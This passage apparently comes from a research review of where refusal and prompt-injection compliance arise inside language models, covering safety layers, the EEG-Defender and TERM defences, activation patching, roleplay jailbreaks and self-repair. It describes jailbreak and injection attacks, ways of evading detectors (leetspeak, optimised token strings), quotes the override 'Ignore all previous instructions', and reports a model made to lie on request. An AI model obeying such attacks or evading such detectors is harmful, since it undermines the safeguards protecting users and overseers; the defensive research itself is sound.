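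Differences in method probably explain much of the remaining disagreement. Deleting an early layer changes the input to every layer above it, so refusal can fail even if a later layer normally produces it. The deletion search also stops at the first harmful answer, so if it works upwards from the bottom, as the description suggests, it will tend to record early layers. Copying weights shows only what safety training changed. The model may already have been able to recognise harm before that training, in which case the copied weights might mainly connect recognition to refusal.

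The steady rise in Mohammad's results is in the strength of a signal, which could keep growing after the refusal is already determined. Part of the rise might also come from hidden-state vectors getting longer as each layer adds to them, although that alone wouldn't explain why the signal stays flat for harmless prompts.

None of these ranges would be a safe place to stop the model. Zong and colleagues also copied whole halves of the model, including both attention and feed-forward weights, and tested the results on three sets of 30 harmful prompts. They chose prompts that the safety-trained model always refused and the other model never did. In the RealSafe pair, the lower half transferred 8, 11 and 10 refusals on the three sets, and the upper half transferred 9, 11 and 18. Running only the lower half of that model would therefore discard layers that contributed at least as much to refusal.

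In the Llama pair, by contrast, the lower half transferred 18, 2 and 10 refusals, and the upper half 0, 2 and 0. But no group of five consecutive layers tested transferred more than one refusal across all 90 prompts, so even in this pair refusal seems to need many layers working together. The blocks also interfered with one another, since adding another safety-trained block sometimes reduced the number of refusals in five of the six searches.

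There is also some doubt about whether the reported ranges are real. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, tried to repeat the *Safety Layers* procedure on the same four models and couldn't identify safety layers in any of them. They also tested three methods that pick out smaller parts of a model, such as individual weights or single rows and columns of a weight matrix. They ran each method with ten different sets of harmful prompts and calculated

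overlap = parts selected all ten times / parts selected at least once.

A method that always found the same parts would score 1. Most scores were between 0.28 and 0.72, and they fell substantially when the researchers excluded parts that also mattered for ordinary prompts. For one method on Llama 2 7B, the score dropped from 0.62 to 0.16.

Low overlap between individual weights doesn't rule out a safety range, since different sets of weights can lie in the same layers. The failure to find the layers at all is stronger evidence against one, although it doesn't show which of the two groups made a mistake. Several unrelated methods suggest that processing in the lower half of these fairly small models matters for refusal, but the exact boundaries look unreliable.

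### How EEG-Defender works

Zhao, Dou and Huang built a defence on the finding that early layers detect jailbreaks better than late ones. They reduced the hidden states of 60 harmless prompts, 60 plain harmful requests and 60 working jailbreaks to two dimensions and plotted them. At layers 6 and 8, the jailbreaks lay close to the harmful requests. They had moved slightly towards the harmless prompts by layer 12, and much further by layers 28 and 32. They ended up scattered across the plot in Llama 2 and near the boundary between the two groups in Vicuna.

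In a forum post, Hoffend (2025) describes a similar difference in the much larger Llama 3.1 70B, where the harm signal rose through all 80 layers for ordinary harmful prompts but peaked early for jailbreaks. If that holds more widely, Mohammad's steady rise and the drift in *EEG-Defender* could both be correct findings about different kinds of prompt.

The drift may occur because hidden states near the end of the model largely reflect the next word. The researchers deliberately plotted jailbreaks that work, so the model is about to begin a helpful reply, just as it would for a harmless request. The two kinds of prompt would then look alike in the last layers regardless of the layer at which the model settled on complying. The drift therefore does not by itself show that late layers undo a refusal that was already forming.

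EEG-Defender doesn't depend on which explanation is right, because it uses the early layers only to detect the attack. It works as follows:

1. Collect harmless prompts, along with harmful prompts that the model already refuses. Leave out successful jailbreaks.
2. At each layer i, average the hidden states of the harmless prompts and, separately, those of the harmful prompts. These two averages are the layer's prototypes.
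3. For a new prompt with hidden state e at layer i, calculate the cosine distance to each prototype g: d(e, g) = 1 − (e · g) / (‖e‖ ‖g‖). Set c(i) to 1 if the harmful prototype is closer and to 0 if the harmless one is.
4. Add up c(i) over the first share α of the model's n layers, rounding αn down to a whole number. If the total is above a threshold t, refuse.

Cosine distance compares only the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. If u and v are the harmful and harmless prototypes, each scaled to length one, then c(i) is 1 exactly when

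e · (u − v) > 0.

This is a linear probe with w = u − v and b = 0. It needs no training beyond calculating averages, which is useful when only 140 refused prompts are available, as with Vicuna.

Zhao, Dou and Huang set α to 0.75 for all models, and t to 12 for Vicuna and Guanaco, a third chat model, and to 11 for Llama 2. (Their formula refuses when the total exceeds t, but their description in words has it refuse on reaching t. The example below follows the formula.)

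In a 32-layer model with α = 0.75 and t = 12, the system counts only the first 24 layers. At layer 10, a jailbreak prompt might have a cosine distance of 0.38 to the harmful prototype and 0.45 to the harmless one. The harmful prototype is closer, so c(10) = 1. If the same is true at every layer from 4 to 17 and at no others, the total is 14, which exceeds t, so the system refuses.

The running total reaches 13 at layer 16, so the system can stop there and print a stock refusal instead of waiting for all 24 layers. A harmless prompt that resembled the harmful ones only at layers 5 to 11 would have a total of 7. It would pass, and the model would answer it using all 32 layers.

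The model never answers from an early layer, despite the words "early exit generation" in the paper's full title. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether a model stopped at layer 16 could write a refusal or any other text.

Two examples in *EEG-Defender* show that the method responds to more than the wrapper around a jailbreak. With Vicuna, a jailbreak prompt asking for a bot that spreads disinformation had a total of 20. When the researchers kept the strange wording but asked for a bot that spreads "inspiration and news", the total fell to 7. With Llama 2, a question about fake grassroots campaigns, hidden inside a request for an essay on flowers, had a total of 19. The harmless version had a total of 10, just below the limit of 11.

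The choice of α also matters slightly. Adding layers can only increase a prompt's total, including for some harmless prompts, so the threshold has to rise to avoid refusing more of them. When the researchers kept Vicuna answering about 90% of harmless prompts, using all 32 layers instead of 24 raised the average attack success rate by 5%.

### Results and false refusals

The researchers tested ten jailbreak methods using 50 harmful questions, which gave 750 attack prompts. They also used 300 ordinary harmless instructions to check whether the defence refused too often.

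| Model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, EEG-Defender | Harmless prompts answered, no defence | Harmless prompts answered, EEG-Defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 87.3% | 8.4% | 95.7% | 89.0% |
| Llama 2 7B chat | 27.1% | 5.7% | 94.3% | 92.3% |
| Guanaco 7B | 67.7% | 10.0% | 90.0% | 83.3% |

Zhao, Dou and Huang summarise this as a reduction of about 85% in attack success, compared with about 50% for earlier defences. The 85% is the average of relative reductions of 90% for Vicuna and 79% for Llama 2. By the same measure, the five earlier defences in their test achieved reductions of between 17% and 58%.

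Some of those defences blocked attacks about as well as EEG-Defender on a single model. SafeDecoding, which makes refusal words more likely in the output, lowered attack success on Vicuna to 9.5%, but Vicuna then answered only 77.3% of the harmless prompts. ICD, which puts example refusals in the prompt, did better than EEG-Defender on Llama 2, lowering attack success to 3.4%, but the model then answered only 48.3% of the harmless prompts. EEG-Defender blocked most attacks on both models while letting them answer more of the harmless prompts.

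With EEG-Defender, Vicuna and Guanaco each left 20 more of the 300 harmless prompts unanswered than they did with no defence, and Llama 2 left six more. These prompts were ordinary instructions, so the test doesn't show how EEG-Defender would handle harmless questions about sensitive subjects. On a separate set of real user prompts, the Llama 2 version caught 96.1% of the harmful ones, but nearly four in ten of the prompts it flagged were harmless. Its prototypes came from the training part of the same dataset, which should have improved its results.

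The defence also worked better against some attacks than others. PAIR, in which another language model keeps rewriting the request, still succeeded 30% of the time against Vicuna and 40% against Llama 2. When the researchers averaged all the harmful prompts together instead of separating refused prompts from successful jailbreaks, PAIR's success rate against Vicuna fell from 30% to 1%. But the rate for AutoDAN, which searches automatically for readable jailbreaks, rose from 0% to 61%, and the average over all ten attacks rose from 8.4% to 12.1%, so a single average direction for harm evidently doesn't work for every type of attack.

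All three models have 7 billion parameters and belong to the Llama family, so the results may not carry over to other models. Within that family, the prototypes are partly interchangeable. Replacing Llama 2's prototypes with Vicuna's raised its attack success rate only from 5.7% to 8.1%, but replacing Vicuna's with Llama 2's raised Vicuna's rate from 8.4% to 20.3%.

### Whether detectors work on other data

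More recent work also casts doubt on a single harm direction. In *TERM*, Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) plotted what a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B adds to the hidden state for seven families of jailbreak. The families occupied different regions, and some overlapped with harmless prompts, including ones that only sound dangerous. The researchers treat these plots as illustrations, since reducing thousands of dimensions to two or three can create or hide an overlap.

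Their measurements of a detector are more informative. Instead of training a probe, they used attention entropy, which measures how widely a layer spreads its attention. If an attention head gives weights p(1) to p(K) to K tokens, then

H = −(1 / log K) · [p(1) log p(1) + … + p(K) log p(K)].

H is 0 when all the attention goes to one token and 1 when it is spread evenly. The researchers averaged H over each layer's heads and tested how well the average separated harmful prompts from harmless ones. With school maths problems as the harmless set, the best layers had an AUROC close to 1.0 and were mostly in the early to middle part of the model. With ordinary harmless instructions, many layers scored lower, and in several comparisons the AUROC approached or fell below 0.5, the level of random guessing.

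That result doesn't transfer directly to EEG-Defender, which reads hidden states and uses prototypes built from real user prompts. But the same problem can affect any detector. A near-perfect score may mean only that the harmless examples were easy to tell apart from the harmful ones, and the layer that looks best may change with the examples.

EEG-Defender counts how many layers look harmful, but it doesn't use their order or how strongly each one points towards harm. Including this information may help. Mohammad's detector, HERALD, records seven features of how the harm signal changes across the layers, including its slope, its curvature and the layer at which it starts. A tiny neural network with 288 parameters then uses these features to classify the prompt.

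On tests with adversarial jailbreaks, HERALD had an F1 score of 98.4, compared with 96.9 for the best separate safety model that Mohammad tested. (F1 combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of flagged prompts that are harmful, and 100 is perfect.) Its average score over eight benchmarks was lower, at 89.3 on OLMo2 7B. Mohammad says the method works well because the shape of the signal across layers is more informative than any single layer. If so, stopping the model early would also discard information that helps to detect harm.

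These scores come from fixed collections of prompts, but an attacker who knows about a detector can search for prompts that get past it. Disguised spelling alone can defeat some detectors that read only early layers.

### Detecting at one layer and intervening at another

Dang and colleagues designed their method, TERM, to change the model's computation rather than stop it when something looks wrong. This let them vary the layer where they detect a problem separately from the layer where they act on it.

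TERM first measures attention entropy while the model reads the prompt. If entropy then stays well above that baseline while the model is writing, a running signal C rises from 0 towards 1. The method uses C to rescale what one layer adds to the most recent tokens:

h(l+1) = h(l) + ω · f(h(l)), where ω = 1 − βC, but never below −1.

With ω = 1 the layer works normally. With ω = 0 it adds nothing, as if the model had skipped it for those tokens. With ω = −1 the model subtracts what the layer would have added. The researchers set β to 9, so the layer's contribution changes sign once C exceeds about 0.11.

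With detection and intervention both at layer 12 of 32, Llama 3.1 8B blocked 97.0% of attacks on average, compared with 38.1% without the defence. The average false refusal rate on two sets of harmless prompts fell from 5.6% to 1.4%. Accuracy on GSM8K dropped from 86.9% to 84.2%.

Dang and colleagues then tried other pairs of layers, always intervening at or above the detection layer. The table shows the share of 250 harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts that the model failed to answer.

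| Detection layer | Intervene at 8 | Intervene at 12 | Intervene at 16 | Intervene at 24 | Intervene at 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6.0% | 4.0% | 11.2% | 5.6% | 98.8% |
| 12 | – | 1.2% | 11.2% | 7.6% | 98.8% |
| 16 | – | – | 10.8% | 6.4% | 98.8% |
| 24 | – | – | – | 6.8% | 96.8% |
| 32 | – | – | – | – | 96.4% |

The model blocked between 94% and 100% of attacks in every setting, so the block rate alone doesn't reveal the problem with intervening at layer 32, which made the model almost useless on these harmless prompts. The detection layer made little difference. Even a signal from layer 8 worked well if the intervention came at layer 12.

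The false refusal rate here includes any failure to give a substantive answer, so it doesn't show that the last layer controls refusal. When the method reverses the last layer's contribution, no later layer can repair the damage. Many of these "refusals" may therefore be broken text, as with the Qwen model that ran only a quarter of its layers. The researchers also tested nothing between layers 24 and 32, so intervening could become this destructive anywhere in that range.

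TERM's averages also hide changes in both directions. On Qwen3-14B, 15.9% of attack prompts went from succeeding to failing, but 8.6% did the reverse. The model also began refusing 6.0% of the harmless prompts it had previously answered, and stopped refusing only 1.6%.

Dang and colleagues also ran a test that is close to layer skipping. They prevented ω from going below zero on Llama 3.1 8B, so that TERM could cancel the layer's contribution but not reverse it. The model then blocked only 41.7% of attacks, barely more than the 38.1% it blocked with no defence. Almost all of the protection at this layer therefore came from reversing the layer's contribution rather than cancelling it.

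## Swapping activations to find where compliance is settled

Researchers use activation patching to test whether a hidden state affects a model's answer: they copy the state from one run into another and check whether the output changes. The most detailed patching study of prompt injection finds that the step from registering an attack to obeying it usually happens in the last third of the model. This is probably the best evidence so far that stopping early could prevent something harmful, but it is indirect, because patching changes a state and still runs the later layers, while stopping early skips them.

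### How activation patching works

A patching experiment needs two prompts that lead to different answers and otherwise differ as little as possible. Pola and Balasubramanian (2025), in *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?*, use pairs such as a short record containing "glyph: sigma" and "fruit: orange", followed by the name of the field to return. If the prompt names "glyph", the answer is "sigma". If it names "fruit", the answer is "orange". The experiment then has four steps:

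1. Run the source prompt S and save its hidden states at every layer.
2. Run the base prompt B up to layer l.
3. At a chosen set of tokens M, replace B's hidden states with the ones saved from S.
4. Run the remaining layers as usual and record whether the answer is now the one that S produces.

In symbols, the state of token i after layer l becomes

h(l, i) from S if i is in M, and h(l, i) from B otherwise.

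The flip rate is the share of prompts whose answer switches. Repeating the experiment at each layer gives a curve showing how much the chosen tokens matter at each depth.

The choice of tokens matters as much as the choice of layer. If a researcher patches only the last token of the prompt, a patch in an early layer may have no lasting effect, because attention in later layers brings in information from the other tokens and overwrites it. A patch after the last layer always determines the prediction of the next word, because the output step uses only that token's activation. A curve of the last-token patch's effect therefore tends to rise with depth for almost any behaviour. It is useful for showing where the effect rises and whether it rises further than the effect of control patches.

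Three controls are common. One moves the hidden state as far as the swap does, but in a random direction, to test whether any disturbance of that size would change the answer. Another inserts a state from harmless prompts (a benign donor) to test whether any normal state would have the same effect. The third inserts a state from other runs with the same behaviour, which should change very little.

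### Prompt injection in five models

*Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) swapped activations in five models: Qwen3 with 4, 14 and 32 billion parameters, Phi-3-mini, and Mistral 7B. Each model played a customer service agent instructed to discuss only the products of a fictional company, AcmeCorp. The 300 test queries included blunt attacks ("Ignore all previous instructions"), attacks hidden in plausible stories, and harmless questions. Keyword matching sorted the answers into compliant and resistant, and another language model checked the labels.

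For each run in which a model obeyed an attack, the researchers replaced the last prompt token's state with the average state at the same layer from resistant runs, then let the model write its answer.

A probe could tell attacks from harmless queries with at least 80% accuracy at every layer, but patching had almost no effect in the first 37 to 44% of the layers. Its effect peaked between 63% and 91% of the way through the layers, depending on the model.

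In Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, patches had little effect up to layer 18. The flip rate then climbed steeply and peaked at 91.7% at layer 24. It peaked at 85.5% at layer 28 of 40 in Qwen3-14B and at 77.1% at layer 20 of 32 in Phi-3-mini.

The most convincing control used prompts that Qwen3-4B sometimes obeyed and sometimes resisted across repeated runs, so differences in wording can't explain the results. At layer 24, inserting the average activation from resistant runs raised the share of resistant answers from 57% to 93%. The compliant average left the share almost unchanged, at 54%, and a random shift of the same size lowered it to 15%. Up to layer 16, no donor changed the share by more than nine points.

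Most of the effect came from a small part of the hidden state. Qwen3-4B's hidden states have 2,560 dimensions. Wen and colleagues found the eight directions along which the compliant and resistant states varied most, and patched only those. This flipped 81.0% of answers, compared with 90.5% for the whole state in the same test. In a slightly different version of the test, patching the eight chosen directions flipped 85.7% of answers, while patching eight random ones flipped 38.1%. If patching eight directions is enough to flip most answers, removing a third of the model is a crude way to get the same result.

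Layer 24 doesn't determine compliance by itself. When the researchers replaced only what that layer's attention added, the flip rate was 21.4%, and it was the same when they replaced only what its feed-forward network added. The full patch works much better because it replaces everything the layers up to 24 have added to the residual stream. Wen and colleagues therefore describe layer 24 as a point of leverage on a signal that earlier layers built up. Deleting that layer alone would probably leave most of the signal in place.

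Judging by these curves, stopping Qwen3-4B at layer 18 would cut it off before compliance is settled, but also before resistance is. Inserting the average resistant state at layer 16 flipped only 15.5% of answers, so that state either contains no finished refusal or contains one that later layers overwrite. A model stopped at layer 18 would apparently have neither complied with the attack nor refused it. Stopping after layer 24 would usually be too late to prevent compliance.

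The high flip rates near the top of the model may come largely from changing the first token of the answer, because a model that starts with something like "Sorry" goes on to refuse. The output of layer 36 goes only to the output step, so a patch there can change only the first token, yet it flipped 88.1% of answers. The experiment on Llama 2 that took only the first token from a middle layer is hard to interpret for the same reason.

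### Where the effect shrinks or disappears

The table compares the synthetic AcmeCorp attacks with three other sets of attacks on Qwen3-4B. The varied attacks come from two public collections. BIPIA is a benchmark of attacks meant to be hidden in emails and web pages, but here the researchers put them directly in the user's message. The indirect attacks are inside a retrieved document.

| Layer (of 36) | AcmeCorp attacks | Varied attacks | BIPIA attacks | BIPIA, random control | Indirect attacks |
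|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6% | 1.1% | 4.3% | 4.3% | 8.7% |
| 8 | 7.1% | 0.0% | 13.0% | 13.0% | 13.3% |
| 16 | 15.5% | 3.3% | 30.4% | 34.8% | 16.0% |
| 24 | 90.5% | 12.2% | 69.6% | 13.0% | 28.7% |
| 28 | 89.3% | 10.0% | 65.2% | 26.1% | 28.0% |
| 32 | 85.7% | 10.0% | 65.2% | 43.5% | 40.0% |
| 36 | 88.1% | 10.0% | 60.9% | 60.9% | 43.3% |

On the varied attacks, the flip rate still peaks at layer 24, but at only about 12% (11 of 90 prompts). The random control flipped 1.1% there (one prompt), so the effect is real but small. The BIPIA columns show why the control matters, since the resistant state did far better than a random shift at layer 24, but by layer 36 the two had the same flip rate.

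The indirect attacks are the most worrying case because an email assistant would encounter injections this way. The flip rate rose to 43.3% at layer 36, but the random control also reached 43.3%. Wen and colleagues think the donor was the problem. The retrieved documents covered 300 topics, so the average resistant state mostly reflected a blend of topics. In a separate pilot with 44 obeyed attacks, a donor taken from direct attacks flipped 95.5% at layer 24, compared with 15.9% for the pilot's own average resistant state. That supports their explanation, but the pilot and the larger set aren't closely comparable because the model obeyed 73% of the attacks in the pilot and only 25% in the larger set.

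Disguised direct attacks gave a better result. Their hidden states differed sharply from those of blunt attacks from the first layer on, yet the average resistant state from blunt attacks flipped 96.5% of the disguised attacks at layer 30. Harmless states flipped 42.1%, and random shifts flipped none.

The effect was much weaker in three other settings. When Qwen3-4B wrote out its reasoning before answering, the peak fell to 21%, at layer 31. Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a small share of its weights. Its peak was 6%, against 4% for the random control. The third setting was Mistral 7B as an agent that uses tools, where an attack arrives in a tool's output. Patching a single token did not beat the random control at any layer. At layer 16, for example, it flipped 28% of the successful attacks in one benchmark, and the control flipped 31%.

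Wen and colleagues suggest that in these settings the model settles on compliance over many generated tokens or through several routes. A fixed early exit applies to every token, so the failure of single-token patches doesn't prove that an early exit would fail too. But those failures leave an operator with no evidence about which layer to choose for agents, where an injection can do the most damage.

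### Detecting attacks at the same layer

If layer 24 carries the decision to comply, a detector trained on that layer's hidden states should work well. Wen and colleagues trained linear classifiers on Qwen3-4B's hidden states and tested them against 100 harmless queries full of attack-like vocabulary. They report AUROC scores of 0.888 at layer 1, 0.993 at layer 24 and 0.892 at layer 36. A text classifier built to catch prompt injections scored 0.709.

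They then disguised the attacks in leetspeak, which turns "inject" into "1nj3ct". The layer 1 detector caught 13.3% of these, while the detectors at layers 24 and 36 caught all of them. Early layers evidently respond to the spelling. The researchers treat the match between the best layer for patching and the best layer for detection as support for their account, but this support is fairly weak because they give scores for only three layers, and layer 36 did as well as layer 24 on leetspeak.

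This pattern differs from EEG-Defender's, where early layers caught jailbreaks that late layers missed. The attacks, models and harmless examples all differ, so both results can be right.

An attacker who knows about the detector can also weaken it. With the threshold set to allow 5% false alarms, an optimised string of extra tokens cut the layer 24 detector's recall from 100% to 48%, and the model still complied. Even so, stopping at layer 24 and refusing when the detector raises an alarm looks like a more direct use of these findings than answering from a shallower layer, though the system would still have to run two thirds of the model on every prompt.

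### Instructions, lies and roleplay

Pola and Balasubramanian's experiment on ordinary instructions helps explain the late rise in the flip rate. They patched the keyword of the instruction ("glyph" or "fruit") in three Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The flip rate was high from the first layers, then dropped to nearly zero after a certain layer, which they call the onset. By then the model had already used the information from the keyword, so changing the keyword had almost no effect. Patching tokens that were the same in both prompts never changed an answer.

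Patching the last token of the prompt in Llama 3.1 8B gave roughly the opposite result. It did almost nothing before the onset and began to work soon after it, although less reliably than the keyword patches. Information about the instruction seems to move from the instruction's tokens to the last token, and Wen and colleagues may be observing the same movement. If so, their curve shows when the signal arrives at the last token, after the model has read the attack.

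Adding a second step to the task did not shift the onset deeper. However, the tasks are very simple, with one-word answers and no need for outside knowledge. The results also point to a problem for depth reduction. Because the model may process injected instructions much as it does the user's, cutting layers to stop it from following the first may also stop it from following the second.

An older study, *Localizing Lying in Llama* (Campbell, Ren and Guo, 2023), found a much earlier range of layers for lying on request. The researchers told Llama 2 70B chat to answer easy true-or-false questions wrongly, which brought its accuracy down to 2%. They then replaced its attention outputs over the last 25 tokens with those from a run with an honest prompt, five layers at a time. Patching layers 19 to 23 of 80 raised accuracy to 63%. Patching just 46 heads in those layers raised it to 83% on the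 same kind of question, and the reverse patch made the honestly prompted model lie. On some other topics, patching the 46 heads raised accuracy to only 40 to 46%.

The overthinking result inspired Campbell and colleagues, whose probes also suggested that the model first computes the correct answer and then reverses it. But the reversal happens in the lower third of the model, so an early exit before that point would run only about 18 of its 80 layers.

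For roleplay jailbreaks, the influential layers lie near the middle. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, wrapped harmful requests in a persona, a scenario and a suffix of task instructions. This lowered refusal rates across four models from 41–99% to 0–10%. They also wrote a harmless request on the same topic as each harmful one and measured the distance between the hidden states that the two produced in the model.

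When the jailbreak worked, the difference kept 75 to 80% of its usual strength at the tokens of the request, but only 9 to 14% at the tokens that open the model's reply. When the model still refused, it kept 26 to 30% at those opening tokens. So the model still represented the harm in the request, but little of that information reached the start of the reply.

The researchers then replaced the outputs of selected parts of Llama 3.1 8B with the outputs those parts produced for the same prompt without the scenario or without the suffix. The table shows these results alongside the others. Chowdhury and colleagues number layers from zero, so their layers 10, 12 and 15 are the 11th, 13th and 16th.

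| Study | Behaviour | What they replaced | Layers | Relative depth | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Obeying an injection | Whole state, last prompt token | 24 of 36 | 0.67 | 91.7% of answers flip |
| Campbell and colleagues | Lying on request | Attention outputs, last 25 tokens | 19–23 of 80 | 0.24–0.29 | Accuracy rises from 2% to 63% |
| Chowdhury and colleagues | Roleplay scenario | Three attention heads | 16 of 32 | 0.50 | Harmful compliance falls 56.2 points |
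| | Roleplay suffix | Feed-forward output | 11 of 32 | 0.34 | Harmful compliance falls 33.3 points |
| | Roleplay suffix | Three attention heads | 13 of 32 | 0.41 | Harmful compliance falls 29.5 points |

Differences in method explain part of the spread. Replacing one component's output finds a place where the model writes a signal, whereas replacing a whole state tests whether the signal is already present. Wen and colleagues did not search for the components that build the signal at layer 24, but these would be at or below that layer. Still, no single cutoff could come before all of these behaviours and leave a usable model. An exit at two thirds of the depth would be far too late to stop the roleplay attacks.

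The roleplay edits also increased refusals of harmless requests. In a related test, Chowdhury and colleagues shifted the hidden states towards their average without the roleplay scenario, and these refusals rose by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 points in Gemma 2 9B.

### Why a patch is not a cut

A patch gives the later layers a state in which the model resists the attack. An early exit sends the compliant run's intermediate state to the output step, and skipping a layer only leaves out what that layer would have added, so neither supplies any resistance.

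Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves that the two kinds of test measure different quantities. Suppose that several components each add a number to a score, and that the model resists if the total is positive and complies if it is negative. Write c(i) for what component i adds. Then

patching component i changes the score by c(i) in the donor run − c(i) in the current run,

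removing component i changes the score by −c(i) in the current run.

Neither number limits the other. Khemais constructs a case in which patching any one component flips the decision but removing any one doesn't. Here it is with two components, applied to compliance:

| | Component 1 | Component 2 | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant run | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1.0 | Complies |
| Resistant run | +1.0 | +1.0 | +2.0 | Resists |
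| Compliant run, component 1 patched | +1.0 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Resists |
| Compliant run, component 1 removed | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | Complies |
| Compliant run, both removed | 0 | 0 | 0 | Undecided |

The last row is the closest to an early exit. Removing both components eliminates the push towards compliance and the push towards resistance, so the rest of the model determines whether it complies.

A second theorem describes that situation more generally. It considers two prompts that the model treats differently and removes every component that distinguishes them. If the removed contributions to the two prompts cancel out, both prompts end up with the average of their original scores. If one prompt is a harmful request and the other a harmless one, the model would then refuse both or answer both, and the refusal gap for that pair would be zero. Real networks meet these conditions only roughly.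 In Khemais's small trained transformers, even a relaxed version of the conditions held for about one pair in ten, although the collapse itself happened about four times as often.

TERM gives a practical example of the difference, since it lost almost all of its protection when it could only cancel a layer's contribution instead of reversing it.

The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends combining patching with ablation (switching a component off), partly because several redundant circuits may support the same behaviour. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score other models' answers, has separate modes for testing which components are enough to change a decision, which ones must stay intact, and what happens when a component's output is set to zero. Wen and colleagues' main experiment is the first kind of test, whereas depth reduction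 depends on the third.

### Later layers that compensate

Khemais's arithmetic assumes that removing one component leaves the others unchanged. In language models, later components often compensate for part of the loss, which researchers call self-repair.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) disabled attention layers one at a time in a 32-layer model that was completing factual sentences, replacing each layer's output with its output from unrelated prompts. When they disabled a middle layer, later layers restored about 70% of the score that the model's preferred word had lost. Some of this recovery came from another attention layer that contributed more. The rest came from late feed-forward networks, which normally lower the leading word's score but now lowered it less.

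Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the same thing for single attention heads on ordinary text. If a head directly adds 0.5 to a word's score, but disabling it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has repaired 0.3. They found self-repair in models of several families and sizes, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next, sometimes exceeding the original loss. Possibly 30% of it came from the final normalisation step, because removing a component tends to shorten the vector, and rescaling then increases the effect of everything left in it.

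Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair has a single explanation, contrary to earlier doubts. Instead of deleting a component, they weakened its signal in steps while four models judged statements true or false. The responses mostly followed straight lines, without the jump expected if a backup switched on when the signal disappeared. Of the 81 downstream directions they tested, 68 responded in proportion to the signal, and 52 of those counteracted it. On this account, parts of the model were already counteracting the component, and removing it also removes that counteraction, without any backup taking over.

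An ordinary deletion test can miss components that compensate for the deleted ones. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) examined eight attention heads in GPT-2 small that were already known to act as backups. These heads ranked near the bottom for importance when the researchers deleted heads one by one from the intact model, but near the top once the main heads were gone.

Larger models may compensate less for disabled parts. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) disabled attention heads that retrieve a name from earlier in a sentence until the direct loss in output score was 0.5. The rest of the network restored about 0.55 in a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, but only about 0.12 in one with 12 billion. This is one narrow task, but it suggests that results on small models could make removing layers look less harmful than it is.

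Self-repair mainly complicates skipping and removing layers, because an early exit leaves no later layers to compensate. If an operator skips a layer that promotes compliance, later layers may restore some of the compliance. They may also restore a refusal that a skip has weakened. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) found no single attention layer whose removal stopped refusal but left the model otherwise working. But in *SafeDepth*'s fake news example, skipping one layer turned a refusal into compliance, so later layers can't be relied on to restore refusals.

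Early exit has a related problem because it removes the late layers that reduce the top word's lead. In the four smallest of the six Pythia models that Gupta and colleagues tested, the correct name's lead rose above its final value in the middle layers, and later layers then reduced it. A model that stopped at that peak would be more confident in its answer than the full model. This would be harmless when the top word is correct, but it might do harm when that word begins a harmful reply.

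### Whether the right place to look is the right place to change

Researchers had a warning about this before anyone applied patching to prompt injection. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, studied how GPT-J stores facts, using a kind of patching called causal tracing. They added noise to the subject of a sentence such as "Paris is located in", so that the model lost the answer, then restored the original states at a few layers. The tracing effect at a layer is

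probability of the right answer with the noise and the restored states − probability with the noise alone.

They then edited the weights of one layer at a time to make the model give a false answer. Across 652 facts, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the edit worked, and the tracing effect explained 1.6%. Together they explained 94.8%, so tracing added almost nothing.

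One reason is that the edits worked nearly everywhere, with average success above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence of where the model stores a fact. Wang and Veitch (2025) make that point more strongly in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, with an example in which the best possible edits at random locations worked as well as retraining the whole model. Wen and colleagues have better evidence about location, since their patches failed in the early layers and their controls mostly failed at layer 24.

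Hase and colleagues rewrote layers rather than removing them, so their result is a warning about depth reduction only by analogy. Later tests have had mixed results. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied models that fill in hidden tokens instead of writing from left to right. Tracing and editing success were almost perfectly correlated in one model (0.98) but only loosely in another (0.33).

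*Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) reports a partial success with agents. Causal tests had picked out layers 24 to 31 of a Qwen model, and training only those layers came close to the result of training all of them, with 3.3 million adjustable parameters instead of 15 million. The researchers had also written down two rules for predicting which other models this would work on, and both rules failed.

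The newest test comes closest to depth reduction because it removes what late layers contribute. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar (2026) studied long calculations in which a model writes one wrong plus or minus sign and gets everything else right. In five models with 14 to 72 billion parameters, the wrong sign's lead over the right one usually peaked in the last quarter of the layers, so this looks like an ideal case for cutting late layers.

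Removing one layer's contribution to the sign had almost no effect, except at the end of Llama 3.3 70B. Removing five layers' contributions together greatly reduced the wrong sign's lead in Llama and on one of the two tasks in Qwen 2.5 72B, but barely changed it in Mistral Small or Phi-4. Phi-4's errors on one task were the most sharply located of any model's, yet disabling the 15 layers that contributed most reduced the wrong sign's lead by only 1.34, from a typical value of 17.8.

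Patching and removal gave different results here too, this time in the opposite direction. Inserting an average state from correct calculations repaired almost no errors, even in models where subtracting a "minus" direction at the same layers repaired many. That subtraction flipped between 4 and 93% of wrongly written minus signs in new examples, depending on the model and task. In Llama, it also changed 131 of 138 correct minus signs but none of the 72 correct plus signs. The late layers carried a signal to write a minus, but nothing that marked the minus as a mistake. If late layers carry a signal to follow an instruction in the same way, removing them would not separate an attacker's instructions from the user's.

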